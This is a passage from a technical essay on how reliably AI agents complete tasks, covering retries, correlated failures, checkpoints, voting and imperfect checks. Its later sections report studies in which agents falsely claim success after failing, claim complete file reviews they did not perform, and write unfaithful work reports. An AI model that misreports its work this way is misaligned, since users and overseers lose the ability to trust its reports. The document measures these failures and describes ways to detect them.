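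The changes in ranking are smaller than Khanal and colleagues suggest. The clearest change is between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had almost equal success rates on the shortest tasks (76% and 75%) but not on the longest (34% and 55%). GLM-4.5 Air's reported fall from first place to fourth is doubtful, because its lead on short tasks was a single percentage point, well within the margin of error, and a second set of success rates in the same paper puts it fourth at both lengths. The paper's conclusion places Llama third or fourth on the longest tasks, but its results put Llama sixth.

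Two broader conclusions in the paper are also doubtful. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if every step had the same chance of failure. They treat long tasks as four times as long as short ones, so an equal chance of failure at every step would give Qwen3 30B a 33% success rate on long tasks. Its actual rate was 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

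They also treat greater variance in a model's results on longer tasks as a sign of capability, and recommend choosing models that show it. But the variance of pass-or-fail results depends mainly on the success rate. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 73% on the shorter half of the tasks to 49% on the longer half, which by itself implies that the variance grew by a factor of 1.26, exactly the figure they report. MiniMax M2.5's variance grew the most, by a factor of 2.6, because its success rate fell from 94% to 83%. If a model's success rate stayed at 94%, its variance would not grow, and it would be the better choice.

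Each model attempted every task three times, but the main results are single-attempt success rates, and the "reliability" ranking is just the ranking on the longest tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that a company should test agents on its own type and length of work, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can repeat a success.

### Choosing a summary

A company choosing between measures of typical and worst-case performance should consider who would bear the consequences of a bad attempt and whether anyone can recognise the hard tasks beforehand.

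| Who bears the failures | Hard tasks are recognisable | Hard tasks are not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, over many attempts | Average over the tasks it still delegates | Average over all tasks |
| Different people, each with their own task | Success rate for each recognisable group of tasks | Low percentile over tasks, and the average below it |
| One person who needs the same task done repeatedly | pass^k for the tasks the agent accepts | pass^k over all tasks |

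Average performance is a suitable measure for an organisation that makes many attempts and can absorb each failure, because it cares about the total result. If failures vary widely in cost, it should also look at the average cost of the worst 5%. It needs a separate limit for any harm that it could not absorb even once.

An average is a poor guide to fairness between customers. If an agent handles 95% of refund requests correctly but always fails on those that involve two currencies, the customers who make them gain nothing from its success with others. The company can give two-currency requests to its staff and apply the threshold to each remaining group. If it can't tell which requests will fail, it should set a minimum for the 10th percentile or for the average over the worst tenth.

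The company also has to test how well it can recognise hard tasks. Staff could label fresh tasks as easy or hard before the agent starts, then compare the success rates of the two groups. The agent's own confidence may also help. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often a model gave higher confidence to a success than to a failure, and found that recent models had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. They asked for this confidence after each attempt, so such ratings could help a company choose which results to check, but they don't show that an agent can tell in advance which tasks to refuse.

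Imperfect sorting can be enough. Suppose engineers try to pick out the example agent's 30 dependable tasks, but include six it can never do and leave out six it always can. The agent will succeed on 24 of the 30 tasks they delegate, or 80%, compared with 50% if they had delegated everything. Its pass^5 on those 30 tasks is also 80%, because it will fail on the same six every time.

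## Retrying when failures are noticed

A company can accept a lower success rate per attempt if its agent can retry, as long as the company notices failures and they do no lasting harm. Suppose for now that the company has a perfect check for failures, and that a failed attempt costs only what was spent running it. This is the most favourable case for retrying, because real checks make mistakes.

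If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Turning the formula round gives the single-attempt success rate an agent needs to complete a task with probability *R* within *k* attempts:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

If attempts are independent, an agent can complete 99% of tasks with a success rate per attempt of 99% if it has one attempt, 90% if it has two, 78% if it has three and 60% if it has five. With a constant hazard rate and a 50% time horizon of ten hours, an agent succeeds on 99% of 8.7-minute tasks and on 60% of tasks that take about 7 hours 20 minutes. Five independent attempts would therefore let it handle tasks 50 times as long with the same 99% reliability. Real agents gain far less because their attempts at the same task tend to fail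 together.

### When attempts share a cause of failure

The example agent succeeds on half of its first attempts, so the formula predicts that it will complete 97% of tasks within five. It actually completes its 30 dependable tasks, about 29 of the 30 on which it has an even chance, and none of the other 30:

(30 × 1 + 30 × 0 + 30 × (1 − (½)^5)) / 90 = 59/90 = 66%

Even unlimited attempts would not get it past 67%. The coin-flip agent, with the same average, really would reach 97%.

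Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, shows how much one failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt. The result can take a simple form:

chance after one failure = p(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. The example agent has a ρ of two-thirds, so its chance of success falls from 50% on a first attempt to 17% on a second. The coin-flip agent has a ρ of zero, so its chance stays at 50%.

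Repeated attempts can fail for the same reason, such as a missing permission, ambiguous instructions, or a fact the model has wrong. In *DrSai* (2026), a test of agents on particle physics analysis, most models did better as the retry limit rose from one to nine. But GPT-4o kept failing certain sub-tasks even with nine retries, apparently because it could not follow a complicated data format.

### How much repeated attempts have helped

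Early results showed large gains from repeated attempts, but the gains came much more slowly than they would have if the attempts had been independent. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave a model 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub. The share of bugs it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% after one attempt to 56% after 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. With independent attempts, the model would have passed 56% on its fifth.

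Later experiments used fewer attempts and better agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents built on open models ten times on each of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Huang reanalysed four attempts at each of the same tasks by OpenHands, a coding agent, using GPT-5. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave newer agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved finding and repairing security flaws. This table compares their results with those of *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent tested on SWE-bench Lite:

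| Agent | Attempts | First attempt | At least one success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 6 | 17.9% | 32.7% | 69% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% |
| Devstral 2 | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 4 | 59.7% | 70.0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 57.6% | 73.6% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 99% |

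Retries recovered between 18% and 38% of first-attempt failures. That is a useful gain, but none of these agents came close to 99% reliability, and several would have if their attempts had been independent.

More consistent agents gain less from retries. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 security tasks, more than any other agent, but had only 44 tasks with both successes and failures. Claude Opus 5.5 had 66 such tasks, so it gained more from retries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than both on first attempts, but it cost about four cents an attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus. Given up to four attempts, at a total cost of at most 16 cents a task, Flash completed more tasks than Opus did in one attempt. A company that can reliably check for failures should compare agents by how much they complete for a given cost, because ranking them by single-attempt success rate can give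 the wrong order.

Some results for other kinds of work are similar to the example agent's. In *Bank-World* (2026), Opus attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. It failed every time on eight tasks, succeeded every time on six and had mixed results on 11, so even eight attempts would have left about a third of the tasks undone. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers investment banking, consulting and legal work, the best agent completed 40% of tasks within eight attempts, about 15 percentage points more than on the first attempt.

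Repeated attempts also help on much longer work. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on average, and 68.3% when only its best result on each task counted. These scores measure the quality of the results, so they don't show how often the agent succeeded. Eight attempts cost about $840 per task, and someone without the hidden grader would have to work out which result was best.

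The method for estimating pass^k from repeated attempts also works for pass@k, except that it counts the groups with at least one success. If *c* of *m* attempts at a task succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. For the agent that succeeded 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 2 and 0 times on its ten tasks, averaging this over the tasks gives a pass@5 of 88%, whereas its 70% average would give 99.8%.

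A task with no successes in the data may still be possible. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that a small model had a single-attempt success rate of zero at multiplying four-digit numbers in base 7, but solved 26% of the problems within 32 attempts. For a company, such a low success rate is useful only if attempts are very cheap.

### When to stop

Each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do. For the example agent, each retry halves the number of unfinished tasks with an even chance but leaves all 30 hopeless ones. If an attempt costs $4, the figures develop like this:

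| Failures so far | Even-chance tasks left | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17% | $24 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10% | $40 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.6% | $72 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.9% | $136 |

The company should stop retrying when the chance of success times the value of a success is less than the cost of an attempt. If a success is worth $50 more than handing the task to a person, a third attempt is worth $5 and costs $4. A fourth is worth $2.80, so the company should stop after three failures.

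The company only needs to look one attempt ahead because the chance of success can only fall after each failure. Huang proves this for any mixture of tasks, provided that each task's success rate stays the same, attempts are independent for a given task, and every attempt costs the same. If a later attempt would use a stronger model or new information, the company has to consider it separately.

The example agent is fairly realistic. Based on Huang's figures for OpenHands, the chance of success was about 16% after one failure, 7% after two and 5% after three. Each additional success cost $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth, compared with $0.70 on the first. The average cost per success over all four attempts was only $1.32, so a company that looked at the average might keep paying for fourth attempts when a success was worth $5.

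The same reasoning applies to choosing which task to try next when attempts are limited. An agent working through a long queue can use all its attempts on a single hard task if it stays on each one until it succeeds. The example agent would complete about two tasks on average before getting stuck on one it could never finish. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove that it is better to move on after every failure and return to the unfinished tasks later, however difficulty is distributed.

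When attempts are limited, even a cap of five per task can waste many of them. With 90 attempts, the example agent would complete about 45 tasks by trying 90 tasks once each, but only about 22 by making up to five attempts at each task. Moving on after one failure makes sense only if other tasks are waiting and the failed one isn't urgent.

### Making the next attempt different

A company can improve on these odds by changing something that caused the failure. Technical faults are the simplest case. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends separating faults that may clear after a short wait, such as an overloaded service, from those that will recur on every retry, such as a missing permission. It also recommends waiting longer between successive retries and passing the task to another method or a person when the retries run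 out. Finally, it advises limiting retries across all agents, because many agents retrying at once can overload a service that is recovering.

Mistakes by the model are harder to sort. Identical instructions produce somewhat different attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text, even at a temperature of zero. Rewording the instructions may change more, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remain sensitive to rephrasing, but a new wording could also make the result worse.

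Leaving the failed attempt in view gives the agent more information, but could lead it to repeat the mistake. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that this "contamination" lowers the success rate from *p₀* on the first attempt to *p₁* on every retry, so that

pass@k = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(k−1))

Yang fits the formula to a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of bugs in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts, where independence would predict 98.6%. The fit gives a success rate of 11.3% on retries. The formula matches the 81.2% exactly, but a formula with one free parameter can always match one number, and differences in difficulty between tasks would also lower the success rate on retries. On the same benchmark, OpenHands started every attempt afresh and recovered 22% of its failures with two retries, compared with 21% for Yang's agent. The agents are different, but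 the comparison gives no evidence that earlier attempts made the retries of Yang's agent less likely to succeed.

Starting afresh may still help, since Zhao found that longer inputs made models less accurate. The agent could get a short note on what to do differently, and *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested what such a note should contain. The researchers studied an agent that writes programs to control robots. After 252 failures, they had it write new programs without seeing the old ones. Retries with feedback succeeded more often than retries without it. But feedback from a different failure, or one fixed set of advice for each task, worked about as well as feedback matched to the actual failure. So the agent probably benefited from general advice about the task, which it could have been given on its first attempt. A company that finds a note helpful in retries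 should try adding it to the original instructions.

Another model can succeed where the first one keeps failing. Claude Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts at 52 of the security tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 17 of those at least once. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that the three leading agents together completed 226 tasks, compared with 198 for Opus alone. This comparison favors the three agents because they had twelve attempts per task between them, while Opus had four.

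For the same number of attempts, using different models has little or no advantage over retrying with one model. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on 100 tasks as coworkers in an organisation, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 79.9% of tasks with two attempts, and the two best models completed 79.5% with one attempt each. With three attempts in total, Astra alone completed 84.0% and the three best models completed 85.4%. Neither difference was significant. The models tended to have difficulty with different tasks, but using several models means including weaker ones, which probably cancels most of the benefit.

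Adding more models gives rapidly diminishing returns. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), the best of ten models completed 126 of 157 tasks, the best pair 137 and all ten together 142. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as predicted by a statistical model based on the overlap between pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, so a company that wants a second model should first consider one from another developer.

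Retrying failures with a stronger model, or with the same model at a higher reasoning effort, can also save money. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines making the first attempt at the lowest effort and retrying failures once at the highest. This is cheaper than always using the highest effort if the savings on tasks that succeed the first time exceed the cost of the failed low-effort attempts. On the security tasks, trying DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first and Opus only after a failure would cost about 82 cents per task on average, less than half the price of always using Opus. It should complete at least as many tasks as one attempt by Opus. The saving would be smaller if the tasks that DeepSeek fails are unusually expensive for Opus.

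A person can supply information that no model has, such as which of two customers a request refers to, but a success that depends on that information is an assisted success. Agents also don't always use the help they get. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that corrects coding agents mid-task. When agents failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the correction (37% of these cases).

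### Checkpoints

Retrying a long task from the beginning discards everything the agent did correctly before it failed. An agent with a half-life of two hours gets through a six-hour task, which is three half-lives long, without a failure one time in eight. If failures show only at the end, every attempt takes the full six hours, and the agent needs eight attempts on average, or 48 hours, to finish.

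Now suppose a check follows each third of the task, and the agent can restart from the last third that passed. It has an even chance of completing each third, so each takes two attempts on average. The whole task then takes

3 thirds × 2 attempts × ⅓ of a task-length = 2 task-lengths

The difference is even larger when the amount of work is fixed. If the agent can do only as much work as eight full attempts take, it would fail to finish about 34% of the time by retrying the whole task. If each third were checked and retried separately, it would fail to finish about once in 56,000 tasks.

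The time saved comes partly from noticing failures sooner and partly from keeping finished work. If the agent noticed each failure immediately but had to restart from the beginning, the task would take about 3.4 task-lengths.

With *n* equal parts, the expected work is 2^(3/n) task-lengths, which is 1.4 for six parts and 1.2 for twelve. The first few checks therefore bring most of the benefit. If each check takes 5% as much work as the task, the total work is lowest with seven or eight parts, at about 1.8 task-lengths, and rises with more parts.

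These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The hazard rate is constant, and the same for every task.
- Attempts at the same part are independent.
- A check can judge each part without seeing the rest.
- The agent can continue from a checked result as if it were starting a new task.
- Splitting the task adds no work.

The second assumption is the least realistic. If the agent can never do the middle third, it will never finish, with or without checkpoints. But an engineer can see from the checks where it is stuck, do that third, and hand the rest back. Zhao's arithmetic experiment with a verified halfway result gives the fourth assumption some support. In software, though, parts that pass their own checks may still not work together, so the finished whole needs a check too.

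Agents are poor at noticing that an attempt is lost. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that only 18% of failed attempts ended soon after the agent made an unrecoverable error. The study recommends limiting how long an agent spends on a repair and then having it reconsider its diagnosis, which would at least make the next effort different.

Restarting at the right moment can help considerably. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested this on 30 attempts that had reached a point where restarting looked better than continuing, running the agent from scratch eight times for each. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued, even though they could use only the budget left over from the original attempt.

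But they had chosen those restart points using success rates measured in many earlier runs, which a company wouldn't have during live work. They also simulated simpler rules. Always restarting at step 10 lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, because it also threw away attempts that would have succeeded. Restarting where a language model placed the mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

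*Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports that early signs in a coding agent's work did little better than chance at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A rule based on such signs can still seem to work if it picks out hard tasks, but restarting doesn't make those tasks easier. Checking a finished part of the work gives better evidence than guessing how the attempt is going.

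### Voting at every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible parts. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

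Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, with no check against the right answer. It completed the whole sequence without an error.

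If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where *k* is the lead required. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. A lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer sequences would need few extra votes per step.

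This worked because the task met conditions that few tasks meet. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny and similar to the others, and the only information it needed from earlier steps was a short description of the disks. Correct answers always matched exactly, so they were easy to count. The cost would have risen exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would have had to match.

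Voting also helps only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate to 23%. For the same reason, voting would not help the example agent with its hopeless tasks.

Even in this uniform puzzle, some errors had shared causes. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. They also suggest rewording the question between votes to stop the same mistake from recurring.

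The puzzle is closer to a very short task done a million times than to a long task, by METR's convention for task length. A company could use the same method to copy totals from a million invoices if the model's misreadings are mostly random. The method would be much less useful for fixing bugs, because two correct fixes rarely match line for line and the hardest part is often working out the steps.

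## Retrying when the check makes mistakes

With a perfect check, a company can let its agent retry until the result is right. But real checks sometimes accept a wrong result, and then the retries stop and the error goes unnoticed.

Say a check accepts a right result with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts. A given attempt then yields an accepted right result with probability *ps* and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted results that are right is

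ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, each retry adds right and wrong results in the same proportion as the first attempt did.

Take *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, and compare an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts with one that succeeds on a tenth. For every 100 tasks, the company would accept:

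| | 50% agent | 10% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right results, one attempt | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong results, one attempt | 5 | 9 |
| Right results, up to five attempts | 88 | 33 |
| Wrong results, up to five attempts | 9 | 31 |
| Share of accepted results that are right | 90% | 51% |

Retries let agents complete more tasks, but the results that pass the check are no more likely to be correct. Weak agents gain the least from retries when wrong results do harm. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, four retries raise the stronger agent's net score from 42.5 to 79, but the weaker agent's only from 0.5 to about 2.

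The formula is quicker to use with odds. The odds that an accepted result is right are the agent's odds of success multiplied by *s*/*f*, which is 9.5 here. For 99% of accepted results to be right, the 50% agent needs *s*/*f* to be at least 99, so *f* can be at most about 1%. For the 10% agent, *f* can be at most about 0.1%. Raising *s* from 0.95 to 1 would hardly help either agent.

### Why later acceptances are less trustworthy

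The formula is too optimistic about retries if some tasks are harder than others. The example agent also averages 50%, but on the 30 of its 90 tasks that it can never do, every attempt gives the check another chance to accept a wrong result. With the same check, the company would accept:

| Attempt | Right results | Wrong results | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 71% |
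| 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 26% |

Over all five attempts, 79% of accepted results are right. With no cap on retries, the share would fall to 63%, because the company would eventually accept a wrong result on every hopeless task.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check and found more wrong ones among those that had taken a model more attempts. Language models that re-marked the same answers underestimated the problem.

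### Resampling with weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write solutions to short programming exercises, at least 200 per exercise on one benchmark and 50 on another. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the check, and a much more thorough set of tests to determine which solutions were correct.

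Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When a wrong solution cost four times what a right one was worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though attempts were free. When a wrong solution cost enough, the best number was zero, so the company would do better not to use the model.

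Stroebl and colleagues also use a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B's performance that divides tasks into easy and hard. Llama succeeds on 87% of attempts at the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and on 13% of attempts at the hard ones. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, 84% of the solutions accepted on a first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on a second and 42% on a third.

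The models are old and the exercises short, so these numbers are a poor guide to current agents. Much of the effect also came from exercises with poor tests. But the arithmetic still applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong results.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derived the same ceiling and reanalysed the data on one of the benchmarks. Across 17 models, *f* rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because stronger models make fewer mistakes but those mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a company replaces an agent that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time. If *f* stays at 10%, the share of accepted results that are wrong falls from 9.5% to 2.6%. If *f* rises to 30%, the share falls only to 7.3%.

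A company therefore can't assume that a check's error rates will carry over to a new model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), language models judged code patches from successive versions of coding agents. Correcting the judges' verdicts with error rates measured on the older version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

### Whether better checks solve the problem

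A better check raises the ceiling on what retrying can achieve, and several researchers have tried to build one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many weak checks into one score. This cut an average of 14.5% from the gap between what a model can produce and what a check can pick out. The gain depends on the work. When Iyengar used the combined score to choose among a model's answers, it picked a right one for 86–93% of questions on a maths benchmark, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On a set of hard science questions, it picked a right one for about 43%, slightly worse than a single call to one judge.

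Asking more judges can also fail. A third of the wrong maths answers got past at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so *s*/*f* fell slightly. On the science questions, nine calls helped by up to 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar proposes having people label a small pilot first, then using it to choose how many attempts and judge calls to use. This came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice in every setting, whereas each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one.

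For code, a company can add a new test whenever someone finds a wrong result that passed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) added 493 tests to 143 tasks in this way. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it and so did every other patch that its language-model reviewers had not marked as wrong. The reviewers could also be wrong. When two people examined 15 of the patches marked as wrong, one agreed with the reviewers on 10 and the other on 12.

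Agents can write tests too, but these also make many mistakes. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had agents write tests for 619 software tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches from coding agents. The last column applies the formula to an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts:

| Author of the tests | Right patches accepted (*s*) | Wrong patches accepted (*f*), at most | Accepted patches that would be right |
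|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 11% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 14% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 26% | 75% |

Results varied widely between tasks, which these averages don't show. Even the best agent had a perfect result on only 9% of tasks, where its tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. Patches were judged by the benchmarks' official tests, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what the task required. In one case, the official tests checked the order of a list of addresses, although the bug report didn't mention order.

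A check can also be impossible to pass. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happened in practice, but *VerifierBench* (2026) found that it does. In one batch of 222 checks written by a model, between 68 and 75 rejected every result on their task, right or wrong. An agent with no cap on retries would retry those tasks forever. Tests that people write can also be too strict. OpenAI says that benchmark tests often come from a particular code change and may reject other valid ways to solve the same problem.

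### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Even good tests cover only part of what a company wants. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge, although four had passed the tests. One of the four lacked core functionality, and none of the four included adequate tests. The staff estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the roughly 1.3 hours the maintainers had spent on the original work.

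That sample was very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

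Maintainers rejected some of the patches for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, so the study doesn't show that half of the patches were useless. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. A company that counts poor style as a failure has a much higher *f* than one that only wants working code, even if both use the same tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

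Human review is also an imperfect check. If all the merged human patches were good, these maintainers had an *s* of only 0.68.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) measured the narrower problem of code that doesn't work. It applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests, but 20% failed the stricter ones. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they failed on other kinds of input.

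The 20% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, which is different from *f*. Suppose an agent's patches pass the original tests on 70 of 100 tasks, and 14 of those 70 are wrong. Adding the 30 that failed gives 44 wrong patches. The tests accepted 14 of these, so *f* is about 32%.

### Agents that wrongly report success

The simplest check is to accept the agent's report that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' reports with what had changed in the systems they used. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, agents claimed success in 45–48% of failures. Across all the customer-service tasks, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a model that reasons at length doesn't necessarily report its results more accurately. On a benchmark of everyday apps, older agents that reported an outcome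 claimed success in 76% of their failures.

In simulated telecom support, where the customer could check whether the fix had worked, agents wrongly claimed success in only 3% of failures. Independent verification may discourage false reports, but the result comes from one type of work and 15 such cases, and Advani does not claim to have established the cause.

Confident closing messages easily misled the language models that judged the customer-service conversations. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model of the words in the conversation did much better. Staff who reviewed the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% using the best language model. Half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and it did worse when trained on airline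 conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse.

Agents also exaggerate how thoroughly they have worked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these and did not mention the gap in another 213. A company that rejected only the reviews that admitted a gap would accept up to 988, of which only 366, or 37%, had covered all the files, barely more than the 32% among all reviews.

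Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The definition of "opened" was generous, since reading a single distinctive line of a file was enough to count.

False claims are common in ordinary use as well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Such a claim doesn't always mean the task failed, because an agent can fix a bug and still describe the fix wrongly. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, overstated success was by far the most common problem. Users sent 4.3 further messages on average to deal with such a claim.

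Yang and colleagues had far more success with automatic detection than Advani did. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record of commands and results, and it scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The newer model probably explains part of the difference from Advani's results, but the more specific procedure also improved the score, which suggests that companies should check each claim in a report against the agent's records.

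### What an agent's confidence is worth

Agents are often far too confident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the most realistic estimates. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but their actual success rate was 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high.

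These estimates can be overconfident and still help sort right results from wrong ones. If an agent gave 95% to every right result and 85% to every wrong one, a cutoff of 90% would separate them perfectly. Agents' actual estimates separate them much less well. Rabanser and colleagues found some improvement in recent models, but only on one of their two benchmarks.

A confidence cutoff is another check with its own *s* and *f*. Suppose it passes 80% of right results and 40% of wrong ones, which doubles the odds that a result that passes is right. If it were the only check on the 50% agent, 67% of the results that passed would be right. Used after tests with an *s*/*f* of 9.5, it would raise the share from 90% to 95% if the two checks made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the agent may also be confident in a wrong result that is plausible enough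 to pass the tests.

A model's internal activity may provide a better signal of success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) used it to predict success and beat methods based on output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task environment. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company can't use it with most commercial models.

### Setting a threshold on accepted work

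The company should apply its threshold to accepted results, because those are the ones people will use. To estimate how many are wrong, it needs someone to examine a random sample of them more carefully than the check does. Suppose the check accepts 105 of 200 first attempts, and a reviewer finds five wrong results in a sample of 50 accepted ones. The estimated error rate among accepted results is then 10%, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

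To calculate *f*, the reviewer also has to sample the rejected results. If two of 40 sampled results are right, about 90 of the 95 rejected results are wrong. The check has accepted about 10 or 11 wrong results and rejected about 90, so *f* is about 10%. The reviewer can use *f* to predict what will happen on hard tasks, where almost every attempt is wrong. If some kinds of task have much weaker tests than others, each kind needs its own estimate.

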